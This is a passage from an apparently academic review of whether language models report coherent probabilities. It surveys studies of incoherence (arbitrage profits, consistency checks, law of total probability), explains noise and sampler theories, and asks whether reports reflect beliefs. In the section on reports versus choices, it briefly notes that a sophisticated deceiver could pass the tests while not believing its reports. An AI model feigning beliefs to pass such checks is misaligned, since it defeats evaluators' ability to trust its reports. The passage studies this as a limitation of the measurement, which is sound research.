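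The repaired forecast does better in every row. This follows from the shape of the coherent set, which is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and has every possible outcome as a corner. Moving from a point outside such a set to the nearest point inside it reduces the distance to every corner. The penalty falls by at least the squared length of the move, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 here. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*, a measure of distance derived from the rule.

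The distance measure has to match the scoring rule, with squared error for the Brier score and binary KL for the logarithmic score. In another of Hess and Levine's examples, exactly one of three claims is true and the reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. Binary KL changes them to 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. If the second claim is true, this repair raises the Brier penalty from 1.15 to 1.58. Squared error changes the reports to 0, 0.305 and 0.695, which lowers the Brier penalty whichever claim is true. But if the first claim is true, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, because the repair gave that claim a probability of zero.

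Dragonevskiy shows that a partial repair, which enforces only the constraints on small groups of claims, also improves the Brier score in every outcome whenever the reports violate one of those constraints. The repair projects the reports onto the set of probabilities that satisfy those constraints. The same argument applies because this set, though larger than the one used for a full repair, is also convex and contains all the possible outcomes.

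### Why the repair need not be what the model believes

The repaired pair of 0.65 and 0.65 implies that a fall of less than one point has probability zero, so the model would be certain that if inflation falls at all, it will fall by at least a point. The original answers don't support that certainty. The repair introduces it because the nearest point of the coherent set is always on its edge, and here that means an atom has probability zero. In the tolerance example, changing each answer by 0.02 likewise rules out the case where inflation doesn't fall and there is no rate cut. The repaired marginals may be reasonable in such cases, but the conditional probabilities derived from them can be absurd.

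Predd and colleagues' geometry does support the weaker claim that, if the model has coherent beliefs about these events, the repaired probabilities are closer to them overall than the original reports are. This follows because the projection is closer than the reports to every point in the coherent set, including its corners. But it would be true whatever those beliefs were, so we can't use it to identify them. Projecting a list of random numbers would also bring it closer to every coherent point, even though no beliefs produced the list.

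Even when projection brings the probabilities closer to the truth overall, it can make individual ones less accurate. Yuan and colleagues consider a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. But if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. Similarly, if a model's first answer expressed its belief accurately and a confusing prompt distorted the second, projection would move the first answer away from the belief.

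The reasoning a model writes before answering may help identify which report to change. Yuan and colleagues tested this with forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. For each question, they generated logically related ones and collected the model's probabilities and reasoning. Projection removed all the inconsistencies and improved the average Brier score on the original questions by 2.8 percent. Predd and colleagues' theorem didn't guarantee this improvement, because it concerns the total penalty over all the related questions.

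Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. It left some inconsistencies but improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. When they trained it without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent, about the same as from projection.

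## How often do language models report probabilities that fit no joint distribution?

Language models often report probabilities that fit no joint distribution. The rate depends on which events a researcher asks about, how the questions are worded, and whether the probabilities come from stated numbers, token probabilities or repeated samples.

### Two early studies

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve were political or economic, such as Britain leaving the European Union and Greece leaving it. For each pair, Zhu and Griffiths asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A or B".

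They then combined the answers into eight sums that are zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people answer such questions, sums that add and subtract the same number of terms average about zero. Sums with one extra added term are positive, and sums with two extra are about twice as large. All four models showed the same pattern.

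Pulling every answer towards 0.5 would explain this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's underlying probabilities are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.42 for both, but it moves each answer a fifth of the way to 0.5. P(A) becomes 0.66, "B and not A" rises from 0.18 to 0.244, and "A or B" falls from 0.88 to 0.804. The second sum is then 0.66 + 0.244 − 0.804 = 0.10. The first sum is still zero because its distortions cancel, so a zero there doesn't show that the answers are coherent.

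Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory in which a forecaster draws N imaginary samples of an event with probability θ and combines them with a prior of strength β. The average answer is then (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β), which gives the pull in the example when N is 8 and β is 1. A rival theory, in which random noise distorts the samples, fits their data about equally well. Larger models in each family deviated less from zero, but none was fully coherent.

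Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, checked individual sets of forecasts instead of averages. They took questions from prediction platforms and news articles and used GPT-4o to write logically related versions of them. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, each question separately and applied ten checks to the answers. The negation check requires P(A) and P(not A) to sum to 1. The conjunction check applies the Fréchet bounds, and the conditional check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

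Like Andrews and Sarkar later, they measured violations by a bettor's guaranteed profit. But their imaginary bookmaker sets prices on a logarithmic scale, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. A set of answers failed if the profit was at least 0.01, roughly what a bettor could make from a model that gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The table shows how often o1-mini failed three of the checks, and how closely the size of the violations tracked the Brier score across all the forecasters they compared.

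| Check | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, platform | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conjunction check is easier to pass than the negation check, so the lower failure rate for conjunctions doesn't mean that o1-mini handled "and" better than "not". If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.6, any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 for "A and B" passes, but only answers close to 0.3 for "not A" pass.

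Forecasters with more consistent conditional probabilities were usually more accurate, partly because stronger models do better on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

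### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Separate checks can miss contradictions that involve several relations at once. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by using all of a model's answers about a stock together to calculate the arbitrage profit, the largest gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee.

The experiment used 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The next day's return would fall into exactly one of four ranges, which give 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The model answered one question per session.

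Mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the profit equals the smallest change that would make all the reports coherent, Mistral's answers were on average about 20 percentage points away from fitting any joint distribution. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, and rounding could not account for profits of that size.

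Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, so even good forecasters can't do much better than historical frequencies. For example, if the four ranges occurred 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent of the time, always reporting those frequencies would give an expected score of about 0.20. The Brier score also averages squared errors over all 14 events. Two reports that are each wrong by 0.2 add only 0.08/14, or about 0.006, to the expected score, but they can create an arbitrage profit of 0.2.

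The two rankings nevertheless had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were generally more accurate. Profit separated the models more clearly than the Brier score did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the difference in Brier score.

### What made one model more or less coherent

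Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. In one experiment, they showed it two stocks and asked about the 14 events for each stock and the 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". Including the joint events raised the mean profit by 0.0024.

Adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit, so this increase alone doesn't show that joint questions are harder. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size, each with eight events, including the four ranges for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four events split one of those ranges according to what stock B did, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In a "dispersed" set, each of the other four was a joint event within a different range, and its probability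 only had to be no higher than that range's. Mean profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from the logical relations between events, not just from the number of questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. A small pull towards 70 percent would be enough to produce a tenfold increase. If every answer moved a tenth of the way to 0.7, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for an event and its complement would become 0.34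 and 0.70. A bettor could then guarantee a profit of at least 0.02, ten times the original average.

Giving the model relevant information did not always reduce the profit. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit, but telling it to count the returns in each range itself and use the proportions as starting estimates increased the profit substantially. Adding a company headline also increased it. For a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was 0.007 to 0.008, about four times the profit for the next day.

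Averaging several sets of sampled answers can't raise the average profit, but it helped only a little because GPT-OSS-120B's answers rarely changed between repetitions.

Grouping the questions helped much more. Asking about an event and its complement together reduced the profit, but pairing events that did not contain one another increased it. With all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error, so GPT-OSS-120B can give nearly coherent answers when it gets all the questions together.

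### Models that return a probability instead of text

Some newer systems answer a yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability and no text. One is Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe released in September 2026 for automated decisions. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 classification tasks. Most of the tasks were to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The rest were to decide what medical evidence supported.

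Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, the researchers asked Qwen whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label applied. They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from its answer tokens and from numbers it stated.

| | Jev | Qwen, tokens | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between P(label) + P(not label) and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
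| Mean of P(label) + P(not label) | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Mean sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Li and colleagues tested each relation separately, so they could trace the errors to particular kinds of question. Jev gave too much probability to statements that a single label applied, which explains most of the excess in both of its sums. Qwen's token probabilities were too low for all three kinds of statement, especially those saying that one of the other two labels applied. Qwen's two sets of probabilities erred in opposite directions on the same questions.

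They also asked Jev every question twice to measure its random variation. That variation alone would have produced a gap of about 0.013, a fifth of the 0.064 they found. Giving Jev all ten questions about an item together left its gap at 0.064, whereas GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B writes its answers one after another, so later answers can take account of earlier ones. Jev's design isn't public, so it is unclear whether its answers can do this too.

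Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether a model's probabilities agree when it first chooses a broad category, such as banking, and then a specific label within it, such as "pay bill". The probability of each category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its labels. Joy gave 2,500 inputs to Jev and to Laya, an open model of a similar kind. Making the probabilities agree would have required moving between 22 and 35 percent of the probability for Jev, depending on the dataset, and between 42 and 69 percent for Laya.

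Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguous category names. Given a request to pay an electricity bill, Jev put all its probability on "pay bill" when choosing directly among the labels. When choosing a category, it favoured "utility" and gave zero probability to "banking", the category that contains "pay bill" in that dataset. Multiplying the probability of "banking" by the probability of "pay bill" within it therefore gave zero.

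The order of the options also matters. Shuffling the labels moved 45 to 55 percent of Laya's probability but only 6 to 17 percent of Jev's, so order could explain much of Laya's disagreement.

Joy's study also shows that combining incoherent answers can raise or lower accuracy. On a dataset with 150 labels, multiplying the two stages' probabilities and choosing the label with the highest product lowered Jev's accuracy from 91 to 68 percent and raised Laya's from 23 to 44 percent.

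### Logical rules and repeated answers

The models in these studies had all been trained to answer questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026). Their method, weighted model counting, starts with the probabilities of several possible continuations, such as "mammal" and "reptile" after "A golden retriever is a". It adjusts each probability to estimate how likely the continuation is to be acceptable. It then lists every combination of acceptable and unacceptable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that obey a rule, here that exactly one of the two is acceptable.

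The method treats the continuations as independent when it calculates the probability of each combination, so its score doesn't test coherence. If a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3, which is coherent, the score for "exactly one is true" is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.4 gets the same score, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The score measures how strongly a model's predictions support a rule, which a test of coherence doesn't measure.

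Support for some rules was weak. For claims and their negations, the models did better than chance on only 16 to 23 percent of examples. Larger models often did worse on implications. On examples such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", the smallest Gemma 3 model did better than chance 80 percent of the time and the largest 45 percent. The larger models tended to give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal". One possible reason is that people write "dog" more often in that sentence, so better predictors of text would favour it.

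In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is coherent, survives rewording, and distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A companion paper, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, calls this set of tests CoherenceBench. In their main experiment, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its confidence in an answer as the share of samples that agreed on it.

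One test used two-step questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. Answering that correctly requires knowing where David Fincher was born, so confidence on the full question shouldn't exceed confidence on the second step alone. For 31 percent of the questions, it did. Some of these violations are probably sampling error, because with 16 samples the full question will often get the higher confidence by chance when the two are equally easy.

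The model's stated confidences broke the rule for only about 5 percent of questions. But nearly all of them were close to certainty, and equal confidences can't violate the rule. The stated confidences in different answers to the same question should also sum to 1, but on average they summed to about 6.

In the companion paper, Matta and colleagues trained a model directly to avoid Dutch books. This improved coherence more than training it for a better Brier score, including on types of questions it had not been trained on.

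### Why these scores do not rank models across studies

Each of these measures can give a good score to answers that are poor in some other way.

| Study | What the score measures | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Griffiths | Average of a sum that should be zero | Errors that cancel |
| Paleka and colleagues | Failures of ten separate checks | Contradictions across several checks |
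| Andrews and Sarkar | Largest guaranteed profit over all events asked | Contradictions with events not asked |
| Li and colleagues | Gap in each logical relation | Uninformative answers, such as 1/3 for every label |
| Joy | Disagreement between categories and their labels | Disagreement within a category |
| Richardson and colleagues | Probability that a rule holds under independence | Whether the probabilities are coherent |
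| Matta and colleagues, two-step test | Confidence in a question and in its second step | Near-certainty about everything |

The same model's score on the same measure can also vary widely with the task. The gap between 1 and Jev's combined probability for a statement and its negation was 0.080 on Li and colleagues' sentence pairs and 0.036 on their medical questions. They cite other audits that found gaps of 0.016 for classifying topics and 0.045 for judging answers. A researcher who tested one model on topic classification and another on sentence pairs could therefore find a fivefold difference even if the models were identical.

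Measured incoherence depends on which events the model is asked about, even when the task is the same. If the probabilities of a label and its negation sum to 1.064, the arbitrage profit from those two answers is 0.032. If the probabilities of three labels sum to 1.14, it is 0.14/3, or 0.047. Asking for all of these probabilities together would give a profit of at least 0.047, because a bettor can ignore any event that doesn't help. An average over separate checks, however, falls when easy checks are added.

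More recent models also do well on some tests and badly on others. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in at most 10 percent of English items. But in 28 to 33 percent of another set of items, their answers moved in the wrong direction when the strength of a factor changed. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability and found a 4.5-fold difference in coherence among them.

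Comparisons within one study are safer because every model answers the same questions, but they still depend on how the probabilities are elicited. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether their ranking of 15 models would hold with different prompts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's stated probabilities were closer in coherence to Jev's than to Qwen's own token probabilities.

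## Does incoherence show that the model's beliefs are inconsistent?

Suppose that in one session a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to inflation falling, and in another it assigns 0.32 to inflation falling and the central bank cutting its rate. No joint distribution can have both probabilities. But the model could have coherent beliefs and still report them badly. There are four possible explanations for the contradiction, and they imply different results when a researcher repeats a question, rewords it, or asks both questions together.

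| Explanation | Question repeated | Question reworded | Questions asked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around coherent beliefs | Answers scatter, but their averages are coherent | The same scatter | Contradictions remain unless the model checks its answers against each other |
| Prompts that supply different information or roles | Each prompt keeps its own answer | Answers shift in a consistent direction | Contradictions disappear because all the answers share one prompt |
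| Failure to compute what the beliefs imply | The same contradiction returns | The same contradiction returns | Contradictions shrink because the model can work out one answer from another |
| No single belief state | Answers may scatter or stay fixed | Answers change without a common centre | Each conversation may be coherent, but conversations disagree |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it got all its questions in one prompt, but that is consistent with three of the four explanations. Repeating the questions was more informative. The model's answers rarely changed, so Andrews and Sarkar conclude that random variation between sessions is not the main cause of its incoherence. Each wording could still cause its own error, which would recur whenever the model got the same wording.

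### How much incoherence can noise produce?

Suppose the model's beliefs are coherent, with probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.27 for "A and B". Each reported probability has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The reported probability of A minus that of "A and B" then has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The model would therefore report a higher probability for "A and B" than for A about 34 percent of the time, even though its beliefs are coherent.

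If the belief in "A and B" were 0.15, the same errors would reverse the order only 2 percent of the time. A high rate of reversals may therefore arise just because the researcher chose claims where B is very likely given A. Averaging several answers to each question helps to check this. With the original beliefs, averaging five answers would lower the rate from 34 to 17 percent, and averaging 25 would lower it to about 2 percent.

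With the same errors, the probabilities of a claim and its negation would add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.056 on average. Li and colleagues found a similar gap for Jev, but random variation explained only about a fifth of it, so we can't tell from the size of a gap alone that noise caused it.

### Errors that push in one direction

Random errors can also produce systematic bias. In a theory of human judgement by Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, people estimate a probability by counting the remembered episodes in which an event occurred. They misread each episode with a small probability d, in either direction. The average estimate of P(A) is then

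P(A) + d − 2d × P(A)

This pulls estimates towards 0.5. If d is 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18. Estimates of small probabilities rise because most episodes don't contain the event, so there are more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it.

These biases cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which would explain why the sum averages about zero for people's answers. Costello and Watts argue that if people used mental shortcuts unrelated to probability theory, there would be no reason to expect the biases to cancel so closely. However, always answering 0.5 would also make the sum zero. Zhu and Griffiths note that this would produce deviations in the other sums similar to those in people's answers, although people rarely answer this way.

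The theory also predicts that the estimates for n mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur, will sum to 1 + (n − 2)d on average. For a claim and its negation, n = 2, so the average sum should be 1. Errors that are equally likely in both directions therefore can't explain the average sums of 1.05 for Jev and 0.74 for Qwen's token probabilities.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the *Bayesian sampler*, a theory that explains the same pull by assuming people combine N imagined cases with a prior of strength β. This amounts to adding β cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. With N = 8 and β = 1, someone who imagined no occurrences would report 0.1 instead of 0. The correction is sensible, since eight cases are too few to show that something is impossible. But people apply it to each estimate separately, so their reports can be incoherent even though the underlying probabilities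 are coherent.

If d equals β/(N + 2β), the two theories predict the same average for every event. They can differ in how much repeated answers vary. For an event with underlying probability θ, the Bayesian sampler gives a variance of

Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)²

With the values above, the standard deviation is 0.14 when θ is 0.5 and 0.06 when θ is 0.05. In Costello and Watts's original version, people count every remembered episode, and the variance is the same for all events. Zhu and Griffiths asked four models each question five times and found the most variation near the middle of the scale. This is only weak support for the Bayesian sampler, because answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary. The noise theory also predicts more variation in the middle if people recall a random sample of episodes instead of all of them.

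To apply the Bayesian sampler to language models, Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that the prompt takes the place of the imagined cases. On their account, a model trained to predict text acts as if it considers many possible probabilities for the event and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt. Their derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports the underlying probability and that the order of the data doesn't matter, though they concede that the second assumption may not strictly hold for tokens. The theory therefore describes a pattern in the answers but doesn't show that models produce them this way.

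### Separating wording from persistent incoherence

Peter Potash designed *Latent Coherence* to find out how much of a model's incoherence comes from wording. The study tests the law of total probability, which for an event X and a hidden fact z is

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

The models had to infer the hidden fact from records in the prompt. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists each source's past record. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. One of the sources is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The plant's overall probability of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

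Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the sum calculated from its other answers. The *residual* is the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model answered 0.365 directly and the other answers were all correct, the residual would be 0.26.

Other items involved diagnosing a faulty pump or judging a claim made up of several smaller claims about invented people and companies. Some versions stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Because the items came from known probabilities, Potash could also measure each answer's accuracy.

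Potash asked 60 items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a residual changes sign from one wording to the next, the model is unstable but may be coherent on average. A residual that stays on one side of zero suggests a more lasting inconsistency. But the average of three noisy residuals is rarely exactly zero, even for a coherent model, so Potash subtracted the noise that averaging leaves behind:

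persistent residual = √(mean of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is the average residual for one test over the three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over all the tests. If the quantity under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise (σ) | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
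| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The first column averages the size of the residuals in one wording. The last column is a root mean square, which gives large residuals more weight, so it can exceed the first column. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

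Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but they differ after the correction for noise. If GLM were perfectly coherent, its noise alone would give the three-wording averages a root mean square of 0.31. The published figures imply that the actual value was about 0.33, so persistent incoherence adds little. Gemini's noise alone would produce 0.29, but its actual value was about 0.40. Averaging over wordings would therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's. However, the intervals for the two persistent residuals overlap, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

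For most models, the persistent residuals were positive on some items and negative on others, so subtracting a constant would not remove them. The average residuals were small and differed in direction between models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the sums computed from its other answers, and Gemini's tended to be lower, which suggests that the models don't all share one bias.

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This relationship is partly mechanical, because the residual can't exceed the error in the direct answer plus the error in the calculated sum. A residual of 0.5 therefore means that at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more, but it doesn't show which one. When the residual exceeded 0.5, Gemini's direct answers had a mean error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for the sums. Haiku's direct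 answers were more accurate than its sums, with mean errors of 0.89 and 1.41.

Potash concludes that persistent residuals show inconsistent judgements. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, because a model with coherent beliefs would also have persistent residuals if it regularly miscalculated what they imply. Potash asked each wording only once, so the rewording noise also includes any variation that would have appeared without rewording.

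### Failing to work out what a belief implies

One of Potash's items shows a clear miscalculation by DeepSeek. The item described 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and others fast. The question was how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek instead gave the proportion that kept their capacity among the batteries actually charged slowly, which was 0.6735 (132 of 196). That figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the line whose slowly charged batteries lasted better. In other sessions, DeepSeek correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rates within each, which together imply the right answer, 0.605.

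The pattern of residuals also fits this explanation. Residuals were close to zero when the pump and news-source items stated every number, and largest for claims with several connected parts described in words. Gemini's mean residual was 0.64 for those claims, compared with 0.08 for its verbal pump diagnoses.

If failed computation were the whole explanation, we might expect more reasoning to help. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs, but did far better when they could reason first and run code. Potash found no benefit from longer reasoning. The two most coherent models wrote the least, at 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer under one wording of a question than under another, its answers were no more coherent. The two findings are compatible if models need some reasoning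 to combine probabilities but gain little from more.

### Several coherent states instead of one

A model's reasoning can lead it to different beliefs in different sessions. Suppose it would give A a probability of 0.3 and "A and B" 0.2 in one session, but 0.5 and 0.4 in another. Both pairs are coherent. But a researcher who asks about A in the first session and about "A and B" in the second will get 0.3 and 0.4, which no joint distribution fits.

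Averaging over many sessions gives 0.4 and 0.3, which are coherent because an average of joint distributions is also a joint distribution. So we can't tell from coherent averages whether the model has one set of beliefs that it reports noisily or a different coherent set in each session. Asking both questions after the same piece of reasoning could help, because the two answers should be consistent with each other if each session has its own coherent beliefs.

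Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test with reports and decisions. They used a model's answers after one piece of reasoning to predict its answers to other questions, either after the same reasoning or after different reasoning about the same case. The predictions usually worked even when the reasoning differed, but they were generally better when it was the same. So a model's sessions seem to share many beliefs, but not all.

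Even consistent answers within a single conversation don't guarantee a stable state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes/no questions about it. If the model has said that its object is a mammal and larger than a dog, its choice could change from a horse to a cow without making any of its answers contradictory.

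Prompts can also change a model's answers without adding relevant information. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of a second stock, its probabilities for the first stock alone became less coherent. Every question about the first stock came with the same two sets of returns, so differences in the data can't explain the contradictions. But the question itself might convey information. For example, a model asked whether the head of the central bank will resign might reasonably infer that there are rumours of a resignation.

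### Do beliefs have to be coherent?

Herrmann and Levinstein explain that, for the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, coherence is a precondition for having any beliefs at all. Davidson held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system. On this view, a severely incoherent set of reports would be a reason to doubt that the model had beliefs about those matters, rather than evidence that its beliefs were inconsistent.

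Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree. People's probability judgements are often incoherent, yet it is still useful to say that people have beliefs. The more coherent a model is, the more sense it makes to describe it as seeing the world in one way. This view allows for partly inconsistent beliefs, but it sets no threshold for how coherent a model must be to have them. It is easier to attribute one set of beliefs to GPT-OSS-120B than to Mistral Small 3.2, whose reports were nearly a hundred times further from fitting a joint distribution.

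Keeling and Street raise doubts about elicitation. If the usual methods don't measure a model's confidence correctly, incoherent reports would be evidence of a poor measuring method and only weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

### Coherent reports without belief

Coherence is also not enough to establish belief. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent, and so is a program that copies its answers from someone else's joint distribution. Keeling and Street discuss the same problem with calibration, where a model could give well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a person who does.

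Suppose, as another example, that a model reports the share of people who accept each claim. If each person's opinions are logically consistent, these shares are always coherent, because each person can be counted under exactly one atom. The model could therefore pass any coherence test without having a view of its own.

Majority opinion can be incoherent. If 70 percent of people accept A and 60 percent accept B, as few as 30 percent may accept both, so a majority could accept each claim but reject their conjunction. Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that could be mistaken for truth in the approximate coherence tests researchers use.

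They therefore add three other requirements for something inside a model to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to answer correctly. It should work the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output, so that changing it changes the output appropriately. These requirements are also matters of degree, and the last is hard to test because nobody fully understands how a model produces its output. Researchers can use probes and experiments on a model's activations, but they can also look at its choices.

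### Do the reports match the model's choices?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs of a roughly rational agent that makes the same choices as the model. The agent can have any preferences over actions and outcomes, and its choices can be somewhat random. If it held the reported beliefs, its choices would have to meet two conditions.

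First, the model's choice must carry no information about the truth beyond what its reported probability carries. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in some and not in others. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, its choices reflect information missing from its reports. Second, as the reported probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill.

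Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent exists exactly when both conditions hold, apart from a technical relaxation of how the agent's randomness works. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. Each model reported a probability in one session and chose in another to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

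All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the model's choice to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and only Llama's answers about fever clearly violated it.

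Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes its reports, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too. The tests also don't determine the scale of the probabilities, because they depend only on which cases have the same reported probability and how the reports are ordered. If one set of reports passed, the squares of those probabilities would also pass. But squaring 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation gives 0.36 and 0.16, which are incoherent because they don't sum to 1. Reports can therefore predict a model's choices well without fitting any joint distribution.

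Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities satisfied the law of total probability, and found that the models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this one.

Smolin and Wilder examined the scale directly by giving models the same decision in three forms. In the first, they told the model to act if an event's probability was above one third. In the second, they told it that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they described acting as a bet that would gain two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. Someone who maximises the expected payoff would act at the same probability in all three cases. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet, which could also reflect risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

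Even in the weaker models, the choices in all three forms varied with the same hidden quantity. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities. Some of the incoherence in the models' reports could then come from turning a belief into a number.

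## Does asking directly for joint or conditional probabilities solve the problem?

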